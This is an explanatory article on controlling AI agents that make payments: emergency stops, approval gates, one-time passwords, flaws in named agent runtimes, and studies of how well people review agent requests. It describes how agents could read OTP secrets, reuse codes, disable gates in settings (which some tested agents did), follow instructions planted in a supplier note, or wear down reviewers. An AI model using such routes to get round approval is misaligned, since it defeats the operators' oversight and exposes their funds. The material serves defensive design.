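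In customer-service tasks from another benchmark, which Khan hadn't written, the models sent 71 batches of calls that included a consequential action, and none also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including a run that continued after its user cancelled it, but none described an action taking effect while a person was still deciding whether to approve it. The flaw in the frameworks is well established, but nobody knows how often it causes harm in real use.

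### SoundGate

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that acts as the enforcement point. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it sends SoundGate the identifier of the run and a key for the action, such as `pay-invoice-1047`. The tool goes ahead only if SoundGate replies with a release. SoundGate applies four rules:

1. **Hold until decided.** An action that needs approval waits until a person has decided, even if other branches of the agent continue.
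2. **Cancel on rejection.** SoundGate never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
3. **No duplicate on replay.** After releasing an action once, SoundGate refuses any repeat with the same run and key.
4. **No late effects after cancellation.** SoundGate drops any held actions from a cancelled run and refuses all its later submissions. A leftover thread can keep calculating, but it can't get permission to pay.

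The third rule works only if the key stays the same across retries. If the framework generates a new key each time, SoundGate treats the retry as a new payment. If two invoices in the same run share a key by mistake, SoundGate refuses the second, which is inconvenient but doesn't send money twice.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. In a separate test, it released all 20 legitimate changes to customer records, adding about a millisecond to each. It writes its decisions to disk before replying, so it still refused both duplicates and cancelled runs after Khan killed and restarted it. The results are strong, though Khan designed both the gate and the tests.

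The four rules depend on complete mediation, which means every side effect must pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one payment tool, all four rules fail for that tool. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, and Khan says the main work is finding every tool that needs it. As a backup, the operating system can block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of a payment. File changes and messages between programs on the same computer need separate restrictions. A real payment tool would also need permission to connect to the bank once the gate had released a payment, and SoundGate can't recall that payment afterwards.

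### Tokens that outlast the stop

Many services accept an access token, a temporary credential that the agent includes with each request. A self-contained token carries its permissions, its expiry time and a signature from the server that issued it. The receiving service can check the signature without contacting that server. This is fast and works during an outage, but the service won't detect that the operator has revoked the token.

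Suppose the invoice agent receives a 15-minute token just before the clerk cancels its account at 10:00. If the payment service doesn't check whether tokens have been revoked, a script that is still running could use the token until almost 10:15, making about 1,800 payments at two a second. In this case, the token's remaining life replaces *d*, the propagation delay, in the earlier formula. This is true even if the runtime stopped within a second, because a copy of the token held elsewhere still works.

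The receiving service can close this gap by checking every token with the issuer before acting on it, but it then depends on the issuer being reachable. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a compromise in which tokens last about five minutes and agents must keep renewing them. Once the operator blocks renewal, the agent can continue for about five minutes at most.

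Limiting the number of calls per token greatly reduces what an agent can still do after a stop. A 30-second token that allows one call permits at most one payment after the stop, and none if the agent has already used it. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses these limits in its example of a payment permission. Because the limit applies to each token separately, a runtime that collects ten tokens in advance could still make ten payments within the 30 seconds. The receiving service also has to keep a record of which tokens it has already accepted. Since that requires a lookup anyway, it might as well check for revocation at the same time.

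Some connections stay open after the credential behind them is revoked. An SSH key, for example, lets a program log in to another computer. One task in *AuthorityLens* (2026) requires both revoking such a key and ending the session already open. An operator who only revokes the key may leave the agent logged in.

### What Okta's kill switch does

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, advertises a kill switch that can "instantly revoke rogue agents". Its support article describes a slower process, in which an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too.

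An administrator who disables all three could therefore leave a working token behind. Even explicit revocation helps only if the service receiving the token checks whether it has been revoked. Disabling the authorization server may also cut off other agents that get their tokens from it, so an operator should find out beforehand which agents share a server.

Policy violations and strange behaviour do not trigger the switch automatically. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. Those instructions should include revoking existing tokens and then trying an old token in a harmless request to confirm that the service refuses it.

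### Where the money is

After a stop, the finance manager should check the bank's own records to find out what happened to the €48,000 payment. The agent's conversation isn't reliable for this, because the runtime may have stopped before the bank's reply arrived.

If the payment is still waiting in the runtime, the stop holds it there, and the operator can delete it. If the bank has accepted it for a later date, someone has to cancel it at the bank before that date, using a login that the emergency stop hasn't disabled.

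A recallable payment has left the company's account, but the bank can still ask the recipient's bank to send it back. A recall can fail, and a fraudster may move the money within minutes, so the manager should deal with these payments first.

No technical control can reverse a completed payment once the bank can no longer recall it. A genuine supplier may refund it or deduct it from the next invoice. If the payment was fraudulent, the company can only report it to the bank and the police, and perhaps make an insurance claim.

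Card payments can be partly complete. The merchant first gets an authorisation, which reserves the money, and later a capture, which collects it. Khan points out that if a person approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the money stays reserved and someone has to release it separately.

### Work left half finished

A stop can itself cause harm if it interrupts a task between two steps that belong together. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes AI travel agents, built on leading models, that were asked to cancel a flight and book a later one. They cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable replacement, leaving the traveller with no flight. The agents made this mistake without being interrupted, but stopping them right after the cancellation would have the same result even if a later seat was available.

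A stop can also leave the invoice agent's work half done. If a stop arrives after a payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it again. If the agent is moving records between two accounting systems, a stop could leave some records in both and others in neither.

Even if the agent is allowed to finish its current tool call, a stop can still fall between the two steps, because they may be separate calls. The operator can order the steps so that stopping between them does little damage. The travel agent could reserve the new seat before giving up the old one. The invoice agent could mark an invoice as "payment started" before contacting the bank, so that a later run checks with the bank instead of paying again. Where no safe order exists, the operator can put both steps inside one tool that either completes both or undoes the first.

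### Recovering after a stop

The operator should first preserve the evidence by copying the runtime's logs, the agent's conversation, its queues and any files it was changing before anyone restarts or cleans the machine. SoundGate's log records in order what the gate released and refused, but it doesn't prove that the bank carried out a released payment. Zhan and colleagues scored their experiments from records kept at each action's destination rather than from the runtime's own reports, and an investigator should likewise check bank statements and sent email.

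Next, the operator needs to find out what the agent changed and which other agents used the results. AIRLOCK's records of what each agent read can help trace a problem to its source. In 36 test runs that started from a single symptom, AIRLOCK ranked the true source second every time, behind the agent that had shown the symptom. But such records make the damage look larger than it is, because an agent may read bad data without relying on it. When three AI coding tools revised a document together, 3 pieces of outdated text led AIRLOCK to mark 11 of 22 entries on their shared board as affected, and someone still had to check which entries were wrong.

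The operator can then restore damaged files from backups, cancel scheduled jobs, request recalls and send corrections to people who received false emails. These repairs are new actions, and a hurried one can cause a second incident. Restoring a framework's saved state is particularly risky because it returns the software to an earlier point without reversing anything outside it, so running the work again could, for example, pay a supplier twice. When Zhan and colleagues did this with LangGraph, the software repeated 25 actions on outside systems across the test runs.

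Before a restart, the operator also has to decide what the agent should remember. In one smart-home test, an assistant stored a corrupted schedule in its shared memory before the alert came. None of the 55 runs produced a correct answer after that, whichever containment method the researchers used. After an attack with a forged invoice, MuleSoft's one-step restore would also bring back the fraudster's account number.

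For a safer restart, the operator gives the invoice agent a new conversation, new credentials and a list of paid invoices checked against the bank's records. The operator also removes the forged invoice, clears the old queues and confirms that no child agents are still running. Once someone authorized to restart the agent agrees, it can begin with a few small payments that each need approval.

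## How a one-time password gates an action

When the invoice agent goes back to work, the finance manager might approve each payment with a six-digit code from an authenticator app on a phone. At setup, the app and the company's approval server store the same secret, a long random number. Both can then calculate the same codes without contacting each other, so the app works even when the phone has no signal.

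### Deriving the code

M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, describe a method with two inputs: the secret and a counter that goes up by one with each code. HOTP is short for "HMAC-based one-time password", and HMAC is a function that mixes a secret key with a message. The calculation has three steps:

1. HMAC turns the secret and the counter into 20 bytes that look random to anyone without the secret.
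2. The last four bits of the final byte give a number from 0 to 15. The method takes four bytes starting at that position and drops the first bit, which leaves a whole number below about 2.1 billion.
3. The last six decimal digits of that number are the code.

In the worked example, the final byte is `5a` in hexadecimal. Its last four bits are `a`, or 10, so the method takes the four bytes starting at position 10, counting from zero. These are `50 ef 7f 19`, or 1,357,872,921 in decimal, and the code is the last six digits, 872921.

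Codes up to 483647 are about 0.05% more likely than the rest because 2^31 (about 2.1 billion) is not a multiple of a million. This difference is too small to help an attacker. The secret must have at least 128 bits, which makes it too long to find by trial and error. M'Raihi and colleagues conclude that even an attacker who has seen many old codes can do no better than guess the next one.

If the manager generates a code and doesn't use it, the phone's counter moves ahead of the server's, so the server also checks the next few counter values. An unused code has no time limit, so one that the manager wrote down last week may still work.

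### Using the clock as the counter

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, fixed this by taking the counter from the clock. The phone and the server each count the 30-second steps since the start of 1970:

counter = seconds since 1 January 1970 ÷ 30, rounded down

The counter is 1 at 59 seconds and becomes 2 at 60 seconds. The rest of the calculation stays the same. Most authenticator apps use this time-based version.

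If the manager reads a code at the end of one time step, it will probably reach the server during the next one. The server can accept the previous code as well, but M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing no more than one step for this delay. Clocks also drift, so a server may accept the next code too. ZeroClaw accepts the previous, current and next codes, so each code works for 90 seconds in total.

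### The chance of a guess

M'Raihi and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance that an attacker guesses a code:

chance of success ≈ *s* × *v* ÷ 10^*n*

Here *s* is the number of codes the server accepts at once, *v* is the number of attempts it allows, and *n* is the number of digits. With three codes, five attempts and six digits, the chance is 15 in a million, or about 1 in 67,000. Eight digits would reduce it to 15 in 100 million.

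The limit on attempts matters most because software can keep guessing without stopping. In the February 2026 source code, ZeroClaw's password validator did not count failed attempts, though a setting for a maximum number of attempts followed in March. Without a limit, a program that tries two codes a second has a 50% chance of guessing correctly within about 32 hours.

A temporary block only slows the guessing. AlexClaw, another agent program, blocks an internet address for 15 minutes after five failed logins. If an approval server applied the same limit to codes, a program could still make 480 guesses a day. With three codes accepted at once, its chance of success would be 0.14% a day and about 41% over a year. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend locking the account after the last permitted attempt and informing the user. They also require the limit to apply across sessions, since an attacker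 could otherwise guess in many sessions at once. A company with many agents would therefore need to count failures for each approver instead of each agent.

### The €48,000 payment at the gate

Suppose the invoice agent proposes its €48,000 payment to a new account. In a well-designed gate, the payment goes through these steps:

1. The model emits a tool call with the amount, the payee and the account number.
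2. The runtime finds that payments need approval. It stores the call under an identifier and sends nothing to the bank.
3. The approval server shows the stored details to the finance manager on a separate device.
4. The manager compares them with the invoice and the supplier's records, then types the current code.
5. The server calculates the codes it will accept. If one matches, the server marks it as used and releases the payment.
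6. The runtime executes the stored call. It doesn't ask the model for a new one, which might contain a different account number.

If the manager rejects the payment or doesn't answer in time, the runtime discards the call and reports the failure to the model. An approval that arrives after the deadline should have no effect. The runtime also has to hold any other payments that need approval, including those on parallel branches. Khan found that actions on parallel branches often went ahead while a person was still deciding.

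### ZeroClaw's settings

By default, ZeroClaw requires a code for the shell, file writing, two browser tools and the tool that deletes the agent's memories. Payments aren't on the default list, so the operator of the invoice agent would have to add the payment tool by name.

The operator can also list individual websites or choose from four categories: banking, medical, government and identity providers. In the February code, the banking category is a fixed list of nine site patterns, all for American companies such as Chase, PayPal and Coinbase. A European company that chose "banking" would probably leave its own bank unprotected. The patterns can also miss a site's main address. For example, `*.chase.com` matches `www.chase.com` but not `chase.com`.

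Once a code has succeeded, ZeroClaw's validator accepts the same code again for 300 seconds by default. *TOTP*, by M'Raihi and colleagues, forbids a server from accepting the same code twice. The operator can shorten ZeroClaw's window, but not below one time step, which is normally 30 seconds.

Reusing a code saves typing when an agent runs ten shell commands in a row, but it is too risky for payments. The validator stores only the digits and their expiry time, so a code the manager entered for a file change would also be valid for a payment. If the manager typed it into a chat the agent can read, the agent could attach it to further payments. At two payments a second, it could make 600 in five minutes. A manager who wants to approve ten payments at once should approve a fixed list that shows every payee and the total.

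### A gate that wasn't connected

In the February code, none of these settings protects a tool. ZeroClaw loads the validator at startup and creates the secret if none exists. It then checks a code only when someone lifts an emergency stop. The developers titled the change a "phase-1 foundation", so they presumably planned to connect the tools later.

Two months later the connection was apparently still missing. ZeroClaw's *`security.otp.gated_actions` silently accepts unknown action names* (2026), a bug report from 16 April on version 0.6.9, states that the list of protected actions has no effect. An operator could turn on OTP, add `shell` to the list and restart the program, and the agent would still run shell commands without a code.

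The report is mainly about a smaller fault. ZeroClaw checks action names only for forbidden characters, so it started without a warning when the report's author listed an invented action, `kubectl_write`. By contrast, it refuses to start if the operator misspells a website category. Even if the gate worked, an operator who typed `shel` would leave the shell unprotected and see no sign of the mistake.

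According to ZeroClaw's bug report #5810, an earlier issue about connecting the gate to the tools, #1159, was marked as completed although the source code didn't contain the work. A newer request, #3767, was still open. Issue #5810 was also still open in late May, labeled as accepted and high-risk. In June, ZeroClaw's documentation still stated that each listed action needs a code.

A later release may have closed the gap. To check, an operator can list `shell` as a protected tool, ask the agent to run a harmless command and see whether it runs without a code. They should repeat the test for every protected tool and after every upgrade. A gate that silently does nothing can be worse than no gate, because the operator may give the agent more dangerous tools, believing that a person will approve each use.

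### LibreFang's approvals

LibreFang, another agent runtime, documents a more complete process in *Approvals & TOTP Second Factor*. Its sample settings require approval to run shell commands, write or delete files, and apply patches. The approver sees the tool's name, a risk level and the exact arguments. They can also correct a rejected call and run it again, for example with a different file path.

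LibreFang can require a one-time password in addition to approval. This is off by default, and the operator can turn it on for every protected tool or only for the most dangerous ones. The log records who made each decision and whether they used a password.

A request expires after 60 seconds unless the operator sets another limit between 10 and 300 seconds. LibreFang then rejects the action by default, but the operator can configure it to repeat the request once or let the action proceed. Letting the action proceed makes the gate fail open, so a payment would go through whenever the manager was too busy to answer. Even the five-minute maximum is short for a manager in a meeting, so some requests for genuine payments will expire and the agent would have to propose them again.

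After the manager enters a correct code, LibreFang doesn't ask for another in the same session for 30 seconds. The manager must still approve each request, so this is much safer than a code that stays valid for any action for five minutes. But LibreFang requires codes to stop someone with a stolen access token from approving actions, and during those 30 seconds the token alone may be enough.

LibreFang handles batch approval inconsistently. Its dashboard disables the "Batch Approve" button when approvals need codes, to prevent someone from approving everything with one stolen code. But the `approve_all` command approves every pending request in a session with a single code. If the invoice agent had forty payments waiting, one code could release them all. An operator who wants a separate code for each payment needs to block that command.

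LibreFang also issues ten recovery codes in case the manager loses the phone. Each works once in place of a normal code, and can also remove the second factor altogether. They are more useful to a thief than a normal code because they don't change every 30 seconds. LibreFang advises users to keep them in a password manager, away from the access token. All of this comes from the developers' own documentation, so an operator should test LibreFang's gate in the same way as ZeroClaw's.

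### What a correct code proves

A correct code proves only that whoever entered it had the secret or the device. It doesn't identify the person or show that anyone read or understood the payment. A manager who approves forty payments a day may type the codes without reading the payments.

An ordinary code also contains no information about the payment. Suppose a forged invoice has taken over the agent. The agent asks the manager in the chat for a code to open some old invoices, then submits that code with the €48,000 payment. The server receives a valid code and cannot detect the switch.

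The gap grows when one approval covers many actions. ZeroClaw's *feat: harden non-CLI approval governance and runtime policy sync* includes a chat command, `/approve`, that saves an approval for a named tool. If the manager used it for a payment tool, later payments to any account would need no approval until somebody typed `/unapprove`. ClawHub's *Otp Challenger*, an add-on for the OpenClaw agent, keeps a successful check valid for 24 hours by default. A code the manager enters for a €20 refund in the morning could therefore also cover a €48,000 transfer that afternoon.

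### Tying the code to the payment

The manager's device can include the payment in the calculation. M'Raihi and colleagues describe an optional data field as a possible extension of HOTP, outside the standard itself. Their examples are an address and a PIN, but an amount and an account number would work just as well:

code = last six digits of truncate(HMAC(secret, counter, amount, account number))

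The manager's device calculates a code from the amount, €48,000, and the supplier's account number. If the agent submits that code with a fraudster's account number, the server calculates a different code and refuses the payment. There is about a one in a million chance that the two codes match. The amount and account number need a fixed length or a separator. Otherwise, an amount of 48 followed by account 0001 would produce the same input as an amount of 480 followed by account 001.

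Ordinary authenticator apps can't do this, because they generate codes from only the secret and the time. The manager needs an app or a card reader that also accepts the payment details. The account number should come from the company's supplier records, or from a phone call to the supplier if the account is new. If the manager copies it from the agent's message instead, the code will be valid for a payment to the fraudster.

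European payment rules already require this kind of link, called dynamic linking, for many online payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Some business-only payment systems can be exempt, so the operator should ask the bank whether its payments have this protection. If they do, the bank provides a second check that still works if the company's own gate fails.

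An approval server can provide part of this protection with ordinary codes. In LibreFang, the approver submits the code with the identifier of one request. If the runtime then executes exactly the stored call, the agent can't change the payment after the approval. Someone who intercepted the code before the approver used it could still use it to approve a different request.

None of these methods can detect a forged invoice. If the manager believes the invoice is genuine, the code will match the amount and the account, and the bank will pay the fraudster.

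### Phone approvals and passkeys

Many banks have replaced typed codes with an approval in a phone app. The app displays the amount and the payee, and the customer confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN. The phone then signs those details with a private key that stays on the device. The bank checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify approvals but can't create them. A company could use the same method to approve its agents' actions. Approving with a fingerprint is quicker than typing a code, but it's also easier to do without reading the details.

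A passkey is a private key that a person uses to log in to a website. The website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it. The browser offers the passkey only to the website it belongs to, so a fake approval page can't collect a signature that works on the real one. A six-digit code lacks this protection because a person can type it into any page. The usual passkey prompt shows the website's name but not the payment, so the manager has to rely on the web page for the details. The approval server also has to link each challenge to one payment.

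| Method | Does the approval fit only one payment? | Does the approver's device show the payment? | What could an intruder do with the server's copy of the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary six-digit code | No | No | Create valid codes |
| Code calculated from the payment | Yes | Yes, if the approver enters or scans the details there | Create valid codes |
| Signed approval in a phone app | Yes | Yes | Only check signatures |
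| Passkey | Only if the server links the challenge to the payment | Usually only on the web page | Only check signatures |

For large payments, the signed approval in a phone app is the best of the four methods, because the signature covers the details the manager saw and the server stores no secret that a thief could use to forge an approval. An ordinary code is cheaper to set up and is still useful against somebody who has stolen only a password or an access token.

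### Keeping the secret away from the agent

With ordinary one-time passwords, anything that can read the server's copy of the secret can approve its own actions. Computing a password from the secret takes only a few lines of code, which a capable agent can write in seconds. M'Raihi and colleagues therefore want only the validation system to have access to the secret. They recommend encrypting it with tamper-resistant hardware and decrypting it only while checking a password.

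ZeroClaw falls short of this. It encrypts the secret by default and saves it in its configuration folder, but the program decrypts the file without asking for a password. As with the stop file, an agent with an unrestricted shell under the same account could probably get at the secret. ZeroClaw also prints the secret once, inside the link that sets up the authenticator app. If the program first starts as a background service, that link may end up in a log that the agent can read.

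The add-on from ClawHub looks even weaker. It reads the secret from an environment variable or from OpenClaw's configuration file, and by default records successful checks in a file in a `memory` folder. An agent with shell access could probably read the secret or edit that record. It could also skip the check, which is a few lines that the script's author must remember to put before the sensitive action.

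Some companies send codes by email or text message instead. The invoice agent reads the accounts department's inbox, so it could read any code that arrives there. It could also read a texted code if the manager's phone copies text messages to a computer that the agent controls.

The approval screen needs the same separation. If the agent controls a browser where the manager is logged in, it may be able to press the "approve" button. LibreFang's sample commands send approvals to an address on the computer that runs LibreFang. An agent with a shell on that computer might reach the same address. If it also found an access token, the code would be the only remaining barrier.

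If the model writes the description on the approval screen, it can present a €48,000 transfer to a stranger as a routine refund. The approval server should therefore display the arguments from the stored tool call and look up the payee in the company's own records. The server can show the model's explanation separately, labeled as the model's.

An agent could also try to switch the gate off in the settings, as the agents in Hossain and Mahmud's tests did with other limits. LibreFang always requires approval for the tools that change its configuration or reload the program, even when the request comes from a sender on its trusted list. This doesn't stop an agent that can edit the settings file without those tools.

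It is safest to run the approval server on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to, and to keep the secret, the approval rules and the log there. The key for the bank belongs there too, because an agent with its own copy can skip approval and pay the fraudster directly.

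## Which actions need approval and how well people judge them

A finance manager who has to approve every tool call will probably stop reading them. But if the operator asks for approval too rarely, the agent can do serious damage before anyone sees a request. Which actions need approval therefore depends on what each action can do and on how many requests one person can judge well.

### Criteria for a gate

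The most useful criterion for requiring approval is whether someone can undo the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, software makes most of the approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files in its project folder without any check because developers can review those edits through version control. A payment has no earlier version to restore, so by this criterion it needs approval.

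The value at risk is easier to measure, so an operator can set one limit for each payment and another for the day's total. Actions that affect outsiders deserve more caution than their monetary value alone would justify, because the company can correct its own ledger but can't take back a confidential email once a stranger has read it.

Changing its own permissions may be the most dangerous thing an agent does, even if it costs no money, because the change affects everything the agent does afterwards. Auto mode's default rules block the agent from changing its permission settings or disabling logging.

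Software developers make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. More than half said they would never grant administrator rights. Reading can also be harmful, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

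The operator of the invoice agent might set these gates:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Value at risk | Affects outsiders? | Changes the agent's permissions? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | None | No | No | None |
| Correct a draft ledger entry | Yes | Low | No | No | None, but someone checks a sample later |
| Pay €1,840 to a supplier's usual account | Not reliably | €1,840 | Yes | No | None until payments reach a daily total |
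| Pay €48,000 to a new account | Not reliably | €48,000 | Yes | No | Approval |
| Change a supplier's stored account number | Yes, until the next payment | All later payments to that supplier | Yes | No | Approval |
| Raise its own payment limit | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | All later payments | Yes | Yes | Refusal, so an administrator has to do it |

These criteria don't cover whether anyone asked for the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Two-thirds of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. It's hard to write a fixed rule for whether an action fits the task, so this is one of the better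 uses of a person's judgement.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

A gate that checks each call separately can miss damage that builds up over several calls. If payments under €2,000 need no approval, a hijacked invoice agent can send a fraudster 25 payments of €1,900, or €47,500 in total. A daily limit prevents this, although an attacker could spread the payments over several weeks.

Limits on amounts don't help when an action is harmful because of where its data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request passes the gate's checks because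 the agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) warn that attackers could deliberately steer agents into such chains. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each new file, so that `report.csv` stays linked to the raw rows. A legitimate file of totals would be linked to the same rows, so the monitor also has to check how the agent produced the file. In 120 attack runs with a small open model, the agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 without the monitor and in 6 when the monitor could block calls. The monitor had access to every event in those runs, which may be hard to arrange at a company with many separate tools.

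### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but 62% have either used a mode that skips the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

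Developers' accounts suggest that many don't read permission requests closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people tend to overstate their diligence. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

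*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of things going wrong with AI agents and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Automatic approval, nicknamed "YOLO mode", lets an agent act without asking. It played a part in 80 reports and uninformative approval prompts in 31, with some overlap.

### How many bad requests people catch

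Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. Each saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and hasty testers may have reached 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Still, the experiment was large, and the testers caught very few of the planted commands.

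People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time. Some of the seven were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

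Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the requests that broke the instructions.

The catch rates of 13.6%, 45% and 59.6% come from very different tasks, but they probably differ partly because bad requests were more common in some tasks than in others. Reviewers who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to keep looking. A finance manager may see one forged invoice among thousands of genuine ones, which is closer to what Anthropic's testers faced.

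People also miss problems when they aren't prompted for a decision. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, using agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. Technical experts were often easier to deceive than other participants.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They often missed defects that produced no error while feeling highly confident, but they readily spotted faulty work when a check visibly failed. A payment to the wrong account produces no error either, but the approval server can display a warning whenever the account number differs from the one in the supplier's records.

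### Two hundred requests a day

If the company's agents send the finance manager 200 requests a day, reviewing each one for 15 seconds takes 50 minutes. Spending 3 seconds on each cuts that to 10 minutes, so a busy manager has a reason to skim.

Fifteen seconds may be too little time to judge a request. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision and approved 55% of the forbidden requests. With the best display, they took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%. At that pace, 200 requests would take about 1 hour and 50 minutes, and 20 would take 11 minutes, only slightly longer than skimming all 200.

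Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every bad request up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

chance of a catch = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the manager would reach the minimum at the 65th request. If bad requests were spread evenly over a day with 200 requests, the manager would catch about 38% of them.

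In Turan's simulation with the same capacity, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though software approved some of these without review. An attacker can also tire the reviewer on purpose. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious request hidden behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time.

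These results follow from the fatigue formula, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. Anthropic's testers suggest that people's judgment does get worse with fatigue, but that it isn't perfect to begin with.

### Typed codes and repeated login prompts

Anthropic argues that frequent prompts make approval a habit. The opposing view is that approval should take more effort, because a manager who has to pick up a phone and type six digits can't approve by reflex, and the log then links the decision to a particular person's device.

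Li and colleagues give this view some support. They found that effective warnings interrupt people's work, but also that the warning has to be easy to check. A typed code interrupts the manager without making the payment any easier to check. Reviewers in the experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues didn't type codes, so the results don't show whether typing improves judgement. The experiments also didn't test whether people take more care when the log records their names.

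People sometimes approve login requests they should reject. In September 2022, an intruder who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in to Uber's systems. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone, and the contractor eventually accepted one. Security staff call this tactic MFA fatigue, after multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity.

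The usual remedy is number matching. The login screen displays a short number, and the user has to type it into the phone app. During an attack, only the intruder sees the number, so the victim can't let them in just by tapping "approve" to silence the phone. Microsoft began requiring number matching for push approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. An intruder can still get around it by phoning the victim and reading out the number.

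Number matching helps people check whether a login request is their own. It helps less with agents, because the finance manager already knows that the request came from the company's agent and needs to know whether the payment is right. Copying a number from the approval screen proves only that the manager had the screen open. Having the manager type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the company's own records would be more useful, because those digits would almost certainly not match a fraudster's account. A code calculated from the payment details has the same advantage. Either check would be tedious for 200 payments a day but bearable for five.

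### Fewer requests and clearer ones

Showing people fewer requests saves time but doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In one version of Yan's experiment, a language model approved the safest actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who judged all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer requests over a full working day.

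Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who judged every action. Yan recruited part of this group later, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that people who write their own rules will enforce them. For the invoice agent, a rule that always blocks payments to accounts missing from the supplier records would be firmer than one that asks for approval.

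Batching replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some coding agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people do engage with them, although a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. If the finance manager approves a fixed list of payments, those to new or changed accounts should come first.

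Clearer descriptions have better experimental support. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, each with 20 volunteers:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
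| The exact action, with its file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the statement in the last row tells the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from adding the statement could be due to chance. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 of those with each of the last two displays. Reviewers also refused legitimate requests slightly more often with the better displays.

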